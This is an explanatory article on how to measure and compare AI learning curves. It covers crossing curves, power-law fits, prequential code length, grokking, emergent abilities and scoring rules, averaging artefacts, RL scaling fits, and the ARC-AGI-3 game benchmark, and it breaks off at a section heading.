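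Learning is often fastest at the start, so it makes sense to double the number of examples from one test to the next. Ghosh and colleagues used 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 examples. Eleven tests at even intervals of about 100 examples would have missed everything that happened before the hundredth. Scores can also depend on whether the evaluator trains a new copy for each point or tests one copy repeatedly during a long run. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each change to the weights, towards the end of a run, so a model halfway through a long run may score lower than a model whose run was planned to end there.

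Each point on the curve also needs repeated runs, because the result depends on which examples the model got and in what order. Ghosh and colleagues ran everything three times with different training strings. The test adds error too, and a score of 60% on 500 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points.

Finally, the evaluator has to decide how much effort to spend finding good training settings for each system. In the experiments of Ghosh and colleagues, the best result came after a median of 7.5 passes through the examples for the Llama-2 family, 12 for Opt and 37 for Llama-3. If they had given every model ten passes, Llama-3 would have looked like a worse learner than it was. They think this kind of mistake explains some earlier findings that models learn better from examples in the input than from fine-tuning, since one of those studies fine-tuned for only one pass.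 A fair comparison gives each system the same number of attempts at finding good settings, rather than the same settings.

### Two curves that cross

Consider an invented example. Model A scores 60 after 100 examples and gains 5 points with every tenfold increase in data. Model B scores 50 after 100 examples and gains 12. After $n$ examples their scores are

$$A(n) = 60 + 5\log_{10}\frac{n}{100}, \qquad B(n) = 50 + 12\log_{10}\frac{n}{100}$$

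B starts 10 points behind A but gains 7 more points than A per tenfold increase in examples, so it catches up after 10/7, or about 1.43, tenfold increases, at about 2,700 examples. To score 80, A needs four tenfold increases, or a million examples. B needs two and a half, or about 32,000 examples, which is about 32 times less data.

An evaluator can summarise each curve by its starting score, its slope, its final level, the area under it or the experience needed to reach a threshold. The area equals the curve's average height times its width, so the table gives the average height instead. These averages are based on the assumption that the evaluator measured both models from 100 to 10,000 examples.

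| Summary | A | B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score (100 examples) | 60 | 50 | A |
| Slope per tenfold increase | 5 | 12 | B |
| Final score (10,000 examples) | 70 | 74 | B |
| Average height, logarithmic axis | 65 | 62 | A |
| Average height, ordinary axis | 67.9 | 69.0 | B |
| Examples needed to reach 65 | 1,000 | 1,800 | A |
| Examples needed to reach 80 | 1,000,000 | 32,000 | B |

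The two averages use the same scores. On a linear axis, the stretch from 1,000 to 10,000 examples takes up 91% of the width, and B leads for most of it. On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase has the same width, that stretch takes up only half. Because the area under a learning curve depends on the axis and the range, both need to be reported with it.

The choice of threshold matters just as much. B needs almost twice as much data as A to reach 65, about half as much to reach 70 and 1/32 as much to reach 80. A single savings ratio can make either model look better, so it is safer to report ratios at several thresholds. The ratio at 80 also depends on extending both lines beyond the last measurement, at 10,000 examples, and assumes that A's line holds for another hundredfold increase in data.

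Small errors in the scores cause large errors in the estimated amount of data needed. If the true starting gap were 8 points instead of 10, the curves would cross near 1,400 examples; if it were 12, they would cross near 5,200. A's curve is so shallow that a two-point error in its starting score changes the estimated data it needs to reach any given threshold by a factor of 2.5.

Changing the unit of experience by a constant factor moves a learning curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. If B uses 40 times as much computation per example as A, B's curve is still steeper when plotted against computation, but B needs 25% more computation than A even though it needs only 1/32 as many examples.

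A final score can hide a large difference in learning speed. Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, compare a model that reaches 90% accuracy after 100 examples and never improves with one that needs a million examples to reach 90% and levels off at 92%. They argue that the first model learns in the more desirable way, even though its final score is lower. It also ranks lower if models are compared by how many examples they need to reach a threshold such as 91%, because it never gets there.

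### A power law with a floor

A straight line on a logarithmic axis can describe only part of a learning curve. Model B's line passes 100% at about 1.5 million examples. A common alternative describes the error rate after $n$ examples as

$$\text{error}(n) = a\,n^{-b} + c$$

The floor $c$ is the error that remains however much data the model gets, perhaps because some questions have wrong answer keys or because the model is too small. The error above the floor is removable, and the exponent $b$ sets how fast it shrinks, since each tenfold increase in data multiplies it by $10^{-b}$. The constant $a$ is the removable error at $n = 1$, so unlike $b$ and $c$ it changes if the evaluator counts data in batches instead of examples.

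With $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.3$ and $c = 0.05$, each tenfold increase in examples roughly halves the removable error. The total error is about 25% after 100 examples, 15% after 1,000, 10% after 10,000 and 7.5% after 100,000, so the gain per tenfold increase falls from 10 points to 5 and then 2.5. A slope in points therefore depends on the range measured, and two models' slopes are comparable only over the same range. Assuming that the first 10-point drop would repeat gives a predicted error of 5% at 10,000 examples, half the actual figure.

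Different parameters in this formula can produce almost the same curve over the measured range. With $a = 0.63$, $b = 0.2$ and no floor, the error is 25.1%, 15.8% and 10.0% at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, compared with 25.1%, 15.1% and 10.0% for the original parameters. Ordinary measurement noise is larger than that difference. But at a million examples, the curve with no floor predicts an error of 4.0%, while the original, whose exponent is 0.3, predicts 6.3%. To estimate the floor, the evaluator has to measure far enough to see the curve bend towards it. No version of the formula fits a curve that stays flat and then jumps.

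### Learning aptitude

Base models are hard to compare by their current scores, because their developers will train them further before release. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI trained the model 801-30B-A3B. Between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, the model's average benchmark score stayed near 65, as if it had stopped improving. But when the developers gave saved copies from this period the same short fine-tuning, the average score after fine-tuning rose from 70.5 to 72.9 over the same period. (The two averages cover different benchmarks, so only the trends are comparable.) Across the ten saved copies from the later part of pretraining, the rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning was only 0.44.

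The same developers propose a measure of how well different base models respond to further training, which they call learning aptitude. They fine-tune each model on the same data for one type of task, test it at several points along the way and fit a line:

$$s_m(N) = b_m + k_m \log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

$N$ is the number of training steps and $N_0$ is the number at the first test. The intercept $b_m$ is the fitted score of model $m$ at that first test, and the slope $k_m$ is its gain per tenfold increase in data. (The letter $b$ has nothing to do with the exponent above.) Neither is enough alone, since a model can start high and learn little or start low and learn a lot. They therefore combine the two. If $t$ is the score that the developers want, the fitted line gets there after this many steps:

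$$N_{\text{target}} = N_0 \times 10^{(t - b_m)/k_m}$$

The data-savings ratio is a baseline model's requirement divided by this number. The same calculation gave 32 for models A and B. Transfer researchers use similar ratios to compare a learner with and without earlier training.

*No Second Run* gives real learning curves for two models, 801-30B-A3B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both have about 30 billion parameters and the same architecture, so the differences between them should come from their training. Of its two benchmarks, BFCL tests whether a model can call software functions correctly, and SWE-bench Pro consists of programming tasks from real software projects.

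| Benchmark | Model | First score | Slope per tenfold increase | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (steps 55 to 3,485) | 801 | 31.32 | 8.62 | 48.65 |
| BFCL (steps 55 to 3,485) | Qwen3 | 40.04 | 3.33 | 46.26 |
| SWE-bench Pro (steps 30 to 1,922) | 801 | 26.95 | 9.15 | 43.37 |
| SWE-bench Pro (steps 30 to 1,922) | Qwen3 | 0 | 5.03 | 8.76 |

On BFCL, Qwen3 starts almost 9 points ahead, but 801 leads in every comparison from step 697 onwards. On SWE-bench Pro, 801 starts ahead and learns faster, so its lead grows.

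A straight line describes these scores only roughly. Lines drawn from the first BFCL scores and slopes in the table would put 801 about three points behind at step 697, but it was already ahead by then. Its scores probably rose quickly at first and more slowly later. Qwen3 scored zero on its first three SWE-bench Pro tests, up to step 120. This flat stretch lowers its fitted slope, though it may have been improving without yet solving a whole task. From step 120 to the end, it gained about 7.3 points per tenfold increase, much closer to 801's slope.

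*No Second Run* gives no savings ratio for the real models; its figure of about 15 times less data comes from an invented example. The ratio would make no sense for SWE-bench Pro, because the two models' scores do not overlap. With the first scores as intercepts, the formula implies that 801 would need a third of a training step to reach Qwen3's last score, and that Qwen3 would need more than 12 billion steps to reach 801's. A savings ratio is informative only at a target that both models reach, or nearly reach, during the measurement.

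The evidence also calls for caution because it consists of one curve for each of two models on each of two benchmarks, without repeats, and because the developers of the winning model ran the evaluation. The pretraining of 801 also included more than 100 billion tokens of AI agents working on programming tasks, some of them produced with SWE-agent, the harness used in the SWE-bench Pro test. This training had prepared 801 for the benchmark, which could explain its high start and perhaps part of its slope. Similar preparation might even explain the crossing on BFCL. A model that can already use tools but hasn't learned the required format would start low and improve quickly once fine-tuning taught it the format. Its curve would be steep because it had less left to learn than its first score suggested.

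### Adding up the surprise

Prequential code length avoids choosing a threshold or fitting a line. ("Prequential" is short for "predictive sequential".) The model predicts the answer to each new example before training on it. Its surprise at the correct answer is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that it gave to that answer. A probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, 0.9 costs 0.15 bits and 0.01 costs 6.6 bits. The model then trains on the example and goes on to the next. The code length of $N$ examples is the sum:

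$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the question, $y_i$ is the correct answer and $p_{i-1}$ is the model's prediction after training on the first $i-1$ examples. On a plot of loss against number of examples, $L$ is the area under the curve. A smaller area means the model predicted well early on.

The sum is a length because it is also the size of a compressed message. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, imagine that Alice has a set of images with labels, Bob has only the images, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. The weights of a trained network with a million parameters would take up about 200 times as many bits as the plain labels of CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, so Alice does not send a trained network. Instead, she and Bob start with identical untrained networks. Alice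 sends a few labels, both train on them in the same way, and their networks then make the same predictions for the next images. The better these predictions are, the fewer bits Alice needs to send the correct labels.

Encoding the labels of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, takes 199,000 bits without a model and 4,100 bits with the best network that Blier and Ollivier tried. On CIFAR10, the length fell from 166,000 bits to 45,300. Memorising labels does not shorten the code, because the model must predict each label before seeing it. A network therefore cannot compress random labels, even if it can memorise them perfectly.

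Training a new network after every example would take far too much computation, so researchers train after each block of examples instead. Yogatama and colleagues split SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, into eight blocks of about 10,000 questions. They trained the language model BERT on the blocks so far, added up its surprisal over the next block, and repeated this until the end. They chose the training settings for each block by the results on the previous one, to avoid tuning on the data they were about to score.

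Yogatama and colleagues then compared ordinary BERT with a version that had first trained on other language tasks. After all the SQuAD training, the two scored 86.5 and 87.1 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, but their code lengths were 102,400 and 31,700 bits. The version with extra training had an early advantage, scoring 62.9 before it had seen any SQuAD questions. However, a large part of the difference in code length comes from how Yogatama and colleagues scored the first block. Ordinary BERT had no trained output layer for such questions yet, so they assigned it the code length of guessing uniformly among the possible answers.

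Code length is an imperfect measure of learning because a good start can reduce it as much as rapid improvement does. Suppose model E has an average loss of 2.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 bits on four successive blocks of 1,000 examples, and model F has a loss of 1.0 on all four. Both have a code length of 4,000 bits, although E learned a great deal and F learned nothing.

One remedy is to split the area at the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats the area above the final loss as an estimate of how much information the trained model has absorbed. For E this is 4,000 minus 4 × 400, or 2,400 bits, and for F it is zero. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this idea by proving that a closely related quantity is an upper bound on the length of a description of the trained weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that anyone can make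 the estimate from the loss curve of an old training run, if the run recorded the loss on each batch before training on it, but calls the method crude and not rigorous. A larger area above the final loss means slower learning when the models being compared end at the same loss, but when they end at different losses it may simply mean that one of them learned more.

Early mistakes also stay in the sum permanently. In one of Blier and Ollivier's experiments on CIFAR10, the network predicted better than uniform guessing after 1,000 images, but its total code length was not shorter than that of uniform guessing until 5,000. A large network that does badly on very little data can therefore have a longer total code length than a small one long after it has become the better predictor. Blier and Ollivier solve this by letting Alice and Bob switch between models along the way. An evaluator who cares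 only about later performance can instead start the sum later, as long as the starting point is the same for every system and fixed in advance.

The code length reflects both the network and the training method. Blier and Ollivier got clearly different lengths from one type of network on CIFAR10 when they added two standard training techniques. Yogatama and colleagues note that the measure ignores the size of the model and the computation needed to train it. It also requires a fixed order of examples and a system that gives probabilities.

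### Curves within a single session

In-context learning produces a learning curve without any change to the weights. The simplest method is to put one solved example in the input, then two, then four, and ask the same test questions each time, in a fresh session so that the model can't learn from the test questions too. The evaluator records either the share of correct answers or the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

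With ordinary text, the evaluator can measure the loss at every position in a long document and average over many documents. The loss usually falls through the document, but the end may also be easier to predict than the beginning for reasons unrelated to learning. A cleaner method is to measure the loss on a fixed passage at the end while varying how much of the preceding text the model gets.

In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to 1.2 billion parameters that pause after every 256 tokens and go over those tokens again. This step, which they call sleep, improves the stored information the model uses to predict later text. To test the models on unfamiliar material, they used 13 software projects that began in 2025, after the training data was released, and measured the loss on the last 256 tokens of each sequence.

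The ordinary model made full use of about 16,000 tokens of preceding code. A model that went over each token twice reached the same loss with 2.10 times fewer tokens, and one that went over each token four times did so with 2.39 times fewer. In the first 256 tokens, before any sleep, both did worse than the ordinary model, so these curves cross as well. Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate only for the ordinary model, which if anything should have put the other two at a disadvantage.

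The four-pass model needed fewer tokens than the ordinary model but more computation. It processed each of its roughly 6,700 tokens four times, for about 27,000 token passes against the ordinary model's 16,000. The two-pass model used about as much computation as the ordinary one. Pretraining also took about twice as much computation for the two-pass model and four times as much for the four-pass model, and Lee and colleagues say they matched the models on training tokens, not computation. The extra computation can still be worthwhile for a user who has little relevant text or wants long answers, since the four-pass model took only 7.6% longer to write its output after a very long input.

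To test learning from examples, Lee and colleagues asked their models to label film reviews as positive or negative, but replaced the two labels with "foo" and "bar". These words don't indicate sentiment, so a model has to learn from the examples which label means what. The ordinary model's gains faded as examples accumulated, while the models with sleep kept improving.

An even stricter way to remove prior knowledge is to use a model that has never seen human language. The model in *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) had trained only on artificial sequences before it read Wikipedia in six languages. Its loss started at 8 bits per byte, which is the loss from giving all 256 possible bytes equal probability. After a million bytes, the loss was between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. These losses can't be used to rank the languages by difficulty, because the standard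 encoding uses one byte for a Latin letter and three for a Chinese character. A loss of 1 bit per byte is therefore 1 bit per letter in English but 3 bits per character in Chinese.

In-context and fine-tuning curves can differ greatly for the same models. Ghosh and colleagues recorded both for 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. With fine-tuning, every model eventually scored above 0.99 on their invented language, so the final scores did not distinguish the models. With up to 32 examples in the input, the most that every model could fit, the average scores of the model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen. Newer and larger models were not always better, since Llama-2-7B beat Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model beat the 12-billion-parameter one.

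Repeating the examples helped fine-tuning but hurt in-context learning, because the copies took up space that new examples could have filled. New examples can also make results worse. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) cites evidence that adding more of them does not reliably improve results, especially for smaller models, because a long input can dilute the useful examples. An evaluator who tests only the largest number of examples may therefore miss a model's best score.

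## What the shape of a learning curve can and cannot show

Two systems can need the same amount of practice to master a task and still have learning curves of very different shapes. One may improve steadily, while the other stays near zero and then jumps. The difference in shape may not mean that the systems learn in different ways, although a comparison with how children learn suggests that it does. A child who memorises the times tables one product at a time improves slowly, but a child who suddenly sees how multiplication works can do sums that nobody has taught her. By analogy, a jump would mean that an AI system has understood something, and slow improvement would mean that it is memorising.

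### Grokking

One well-known experiment seems to support this. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table contained the results of division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap round after 96, as the hours on a clock do after 12. The network trained on half of the entries, with an arbitrary symbol for each number, and got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get almost all of them right. Power and colleagues called this late jump grokking.

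The network must have found a pattern by then, because it could not have memorised entries it had never received. The suddenness of the rise is not evidence of this, because the curve for the training entries also rose steeply, about a thousand times earlier, when the network was memorising them.

Networks can also find the pattern without a late jump. When Power and colleagues used more of a table for training, the scores on training entries and new entries rose more closely together. When networks trained on 25% to 30% of a table that combines permutations of five objects, each percentage point less data meant 40% to 50% more steps to learn the pattern. Going from 30% to 25% would make learning take five to eight times as long, although the final score was perfect either way. For a more complicated formula, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, the networks memorised the training entries but did not generalise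 within the step limit, even with 95% of the table.

The delay also depends on the training settings. One common setting is weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, worked out how it can delay generalisation in linear models. Many different sets of weights fit the training examples equally well, and weight decay slowly moves the model from the set it found first to one that also works on new examples. Its predictions on the training examples stay the same in the meantime. If the decay is weak, the time this takes is proportional to

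$$\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay and $\beta$ is the momentum, meaning how much of each update carries over into the next. With $\beta = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the expression equals 1,000. With $\lambda = 0.01$ it equals 10,000, so the same model would jump about ten times later on the same task. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) tested 84 by 90 combinations of learning rate and weight decay on modular addition, and the time to generalisation was again inversely proportional to their product.

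Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, since Power and colleagues used none in their million-step example, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes a model in which the delay persists without it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) summarises a broader account, in which a network first fits the training data with roughly the internal features it started with, then much more slowly reorganises them into a solution that generalises.

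Researchers can deliberately produce or eliminate grokking. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, which only computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Few people would say that linear regression has insight, so a late jump in a learning curve is poor evidence that a learner is advanced.

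### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

Sudden jumps also appear when researchers plot scores against the size of a model instead of the amount of training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in response that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. The argument applies equally to learning curves.

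Suppose a task has $L$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and an answer counts only if every step is right. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the probability of a correct answer is $p^L$. For ten steps, this gives:

| Success rate per step | Average number of wrong steps | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
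| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

On a task that requires ten correct steps, a model that improves from 0.50 to 0.80 accuracy per step has made a lot of progress, but its score rises only from about 0.1% to 11%. The smaller improvement from 0.80 to 0.99 raises the score from 11% to 90%. Short tests make the jump look even sharper, because a model at 0.50 per step will usually get none of 100 questions right and will seem to lack the ability completely.

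Real steps are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model gets every step right on 80% of the questions and every step wrong on the rest, its success rate per step is 0.80, but its score is 80% instead of the 11% given by the formula. The formula is still a useful approximation. Schaeffer and colleagues gave addition and multiplication problems to four GPT-3 models of different sizes. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump turned into steady improvement. When they kept the strict rule but added more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

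A smooth score can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. This score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Suppose each question has four options, each equally likely to be right. A model that always gives the first option 100% probability has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. That looks like a big improvement, but neither model uses the question. The paper finds that on some tasks models stay at chance until their pretraining loss falls below a threshold, even when the score is continuous. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, likewise lists tasks on which performance still jumps after the scoring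 rule is changed, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation.

Strict scoring does not explain grokking either. Each answer in Power and colleagues' tables is a single symbol, and the loss on new entries rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell, rather than falling smoothly while accuracy stayed flat. Change inside the network may be more gradual, though. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* cites internal measures that track memorisation, the formation of the general solution and the removal of the memorised one as continuous processes. However, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also used continuous internal measures and found abrupt changes.

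To check whether the scoring rule created a jump in the learning curve, an evaluator can easily score the same outputs both strictly and with partial credit, and add questions where the strict score is near zero. If the jump remains after both checks, the scoring rule probably didn't create it.

### Smooth averages of sudden learners

Averaging learning curves across individuals can hide sudden jumps in performance. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam argued in 2004 that the smooth curves in several standard animal experiments were an artefact of averaging, because individual animals usually improved abruptly but at different times.

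Suppose that no animal in a group responds correctly at first. In each session, 20% of the animals that have not yet learned the task suddenly learn it and respond correctly from then on. The group's average is 20% correct after one session, 36% after two, 49% after three and 89% after ten. A single animal whose error rate starts at 100% and falls by a fifth in each session has exactly the same curve. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, the psychologist William Estes warned early on that infinitely many different sets of individual curves can produce the same average.

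Averaging can also change the mathematical form of a curve. Suppose each learner's error falls exponentially, as $e^{-rt}$ after time $t$, and the rate $r$ varies between learners according to the distribution $e^{-r}$. The average error is then

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,e^{-r}\,dr = \frac{1}{1+t}$$

which is a power law, although no individual learner follows one. At $t = 9$ the average error is 10%, while a learner with the average rate of 1 is down to about 0.01%. The slowest learners account for most of the remaining error. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives a general version of this result and describes two other mechanisms that also lead to power laws. One is that some situations are so rare that the learner takes a very long time to meet them. The resulting curves have the same shape, so a good power-law fit does not identify the mechanism.

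Individual curves don't always show whether learning was sudden or gradual. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* plotted separate curves for 20 rodents and found that most of the change took place within 10 to 20 trials, and sometimes almost from one trial to the next. But the method estimated each animal's success rate from 19 trials at a time, which can make a sudden change look gradual. Harris, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, fitted curves to individual rats and found that responding often started late and then increased fairly gradually. A model in which learning is gradual from the beginning, but the rat responds only once learning passes a threshold, fitted the data just as well.

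Separate training runs in AI experiments correspond to individual animals in animal experiments. Power and colleagues averaged the accuracy of three runs for each type of table, and an average of 67% could come from three runs near 67% or from two perfect runs and one near zero. They reported learning time more informatively, as the median number of steps that seven runs needed to reach 99%. It is safest to plot every run and to test at short intervals around any sudden rise.

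An evaluator can also align the runs at the point where each first passes a threshold such as 80%, and then average them. If the individual runs jump, the average will jump too. But a run often first passes 80% on a test where its score was high by chance, which creates a small jump even in a smooth curve. The evaluator can avoid this by using half the questions to align the runs and the other half to draw the curve.

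Even within a single run, a benchmark score averages results over many questions. The score can rise smoothly even if the model goes from failure to success suddenly on each question, because these changes can happen at different times. To tell whether progress on each question is sudden or gradual, the evaluator has to track individual questions and try each one several times at every test.

### Curves that break the expected form

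Evaluators usually expect more training data to help, with smaller gains as the data grows. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) cites many researchers who assume this, and collects cases in which extra data makes a learner worse. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) reviews the field and concludes that the curves are too diverse for one model to describe them all.

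*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measures how common the exceptions are, using a large database of learning curves for standard classification methods, each trained 25 times at every training-set size. On 72 carefully selected datasets, 14.3% of the curves broke the expected form by a statistically significant margin, compared with an estimated 5% at most from chance. About 7% of the curves ended significantly worse than they had been with less data, and about 4% got worse for a while and then recovered. The previous version of the database had only a quarter as many training-set sizes and showed irregularities in 8.1% of its curves, so widely spaced measurements can evidently miss them.

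The shape of a learning curve can give some information about the learner. Only 1.5% of the curves for decision trees were irregular, compared with 28% for simple neural networks and 58% for one type of support vector machine, an older classification method. But much of the neural networks' irregularity disappeared when Yan and colleagues rescaled the input data in a standard way. For another method, linear discriminant analysis, the error peaked when the number of training examples was about equal to the number of input features, so the position of the peak depended on the dataset.

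These results come from methods run with default settings on fairly small tables of data, so the percentages don't apply to language models. But they show the risk of fitting a formula automatically, since the typical fitting error was more than ten times larger for curves that did not improve steadily than for those that did.

### Early speed and final level

Reinforcement learning often produces an S-shaped curve, with slow progress at first, then fast, then slow again. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) studying such curves, mainly with a model of 8 billion parameters learning to solve maths problems. They tested it on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each, and fitted

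$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

The success rate $R(C)$ after an amount of computation $C$ starts at $R_0$ and levels off at $A$. The model has made half of its eventual gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets the steepness of the curve. The formula thus separates the final level from the speed of reaching it.

A change in training can raise a model's final level but slow its progress towards it. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write about 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000, $A$ rose from 0.610 to 0.645, a larger difference than they found between repeated runs. But $C_{\text{mid}}$ also rose, from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours. According to the fitted curves, after 10,000 GPU-hours the run with shorter answers had made 93% of its eventual gain, and the run with longer answers 44%. An evaluator who compared the runs at that point would have chosen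 the setting with the lower final level.

The same formula explains why an early slope can be such a bad guide. As long as $C$ is far below $C_{\text{mid}}$, the gain is approximately

$$R(C) - R_0 \approx \frac{A - R_0}{C_{\text{mid}}^{\,B}}\; C^B$$

The early part of the curve determines $B$ and the value of the fraction, but not $A$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ separately. A run with a low ceiling and an early midpoint can therefore look the same at first as a run with a high ceiling and a late midpoint. In an invented example, runs G and H look the same early on. Both start at 30% with $B = 2$, but G has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 1,000 units of computation, while H has a ceiling of 90% and a midpoint of 1,414.

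| Computation | Run G | Run H |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 32.5% | 32.6% |
| 500 | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 59.7% | 88.8% |

Ordinary noise would easily hide the difference at 300 or 500 units, yet H ends up almost 30 points ahead.

Extrapolation works better once the curve has begun to level off. In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to data up to 50,000 GPU-hours and accurately predicted the next 50,000. But by then the model had already made about 93% of its eventual gain on their fitted curve, so there was little left to predict. They left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because the success rate rises quickly and almost in a straight line then, and often doesn't follow the S-curve.

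The predicted ceiling also depends on the formula. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law with a ceiling to the same run from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and the fit predicted an eventual success rate of 100%. Starting at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the prediction to 74%. The real curve levelled off near 65%, and the S-curve predicted 64.5% from either starting point.

A close fit is not enough to choose between formulas. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning for 200 steps. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line, which rises without limit, against the logarithm of computation. Both usually fitted almost perfectly and were hard to tell apart. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. A run on maths problems alone stayed closer to the straight line, while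 a run on maths and programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted. The forecasts were good for maths but less reliable for programming and planning.

### From the shape to the learner

A rising curve doesn't show whether a model has learned to do something new. Cheng and colleagues compared a model's answers to 240 questions before and after training on maths, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, while the trained model used one of them, a binary search, in all 16 answers, so training had made it choose an existing strategy more often. Across all questions, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was absent from the original model's answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may be new, but others may have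 been too rare to appear in the original model's 16 answers.

On its own, a learning curve shows what score a system reached after a given amount of experience, under particular training settings and a particular scoring rule, and which of two systems was ahead at that point. A flat stretch shows that the score did not change, though the system may still have made progress that the score cannot measure. Whether the curve rose suddenly or gradually, a claim that the system has understood a rule requires testing it on problems that memorising cannot solve. A claim about the final level of performance requires measurements well past the point where the curve starts to bend, and preferably continuing the run to check the forecast.

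## Comparing AI and human learning in unfamiliar games

To compare how efficiently AI systems and people learn, an evaluator needs a task that neither has practised and a unit of experience that means the same thing for both. Moves in a game are a better unit than examples or tokens, because a person and a program can play the same game and a move has the same effect whoever makes it, whereas nobody teaches a person a new skill with 10,000 labelled examples.

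ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small video games, is the most thorough attempt to compare how AI systems and people learn unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 to measure intelligence as he defines it, which is how efficiently a system acquires skill. An AI system plays games it has never seen, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people who were also new to them.

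### Games without instructions

Players see a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo their last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so fast reflexes don't help. The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that its designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and purposeful behaviour.

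Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. At launch, the instruction to an AI system began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explained how to reply. The player must explore, work out what its moves do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. In a game called tu93, for example, the player must get through a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introduction. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Luck plays little part after the first level, because the Foundation accepts these later levels only if a program that moves at random wins them no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

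The Foundation published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps the remaining 55 for a competition in which systems run offline.

To measure how well people play, the Foundation paid 486 members of the public to try the games at a test centre in San Francisco. Testers earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and about 20 minutes to finish it. In total they tried 414 candidate games, and the Foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of the people who tried it, usually about ten, completed every level.

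This is the basis for the Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games. Individual people do much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten testers solved the game r11l, but only two of 14 solved bp35.

### How action counts become a score

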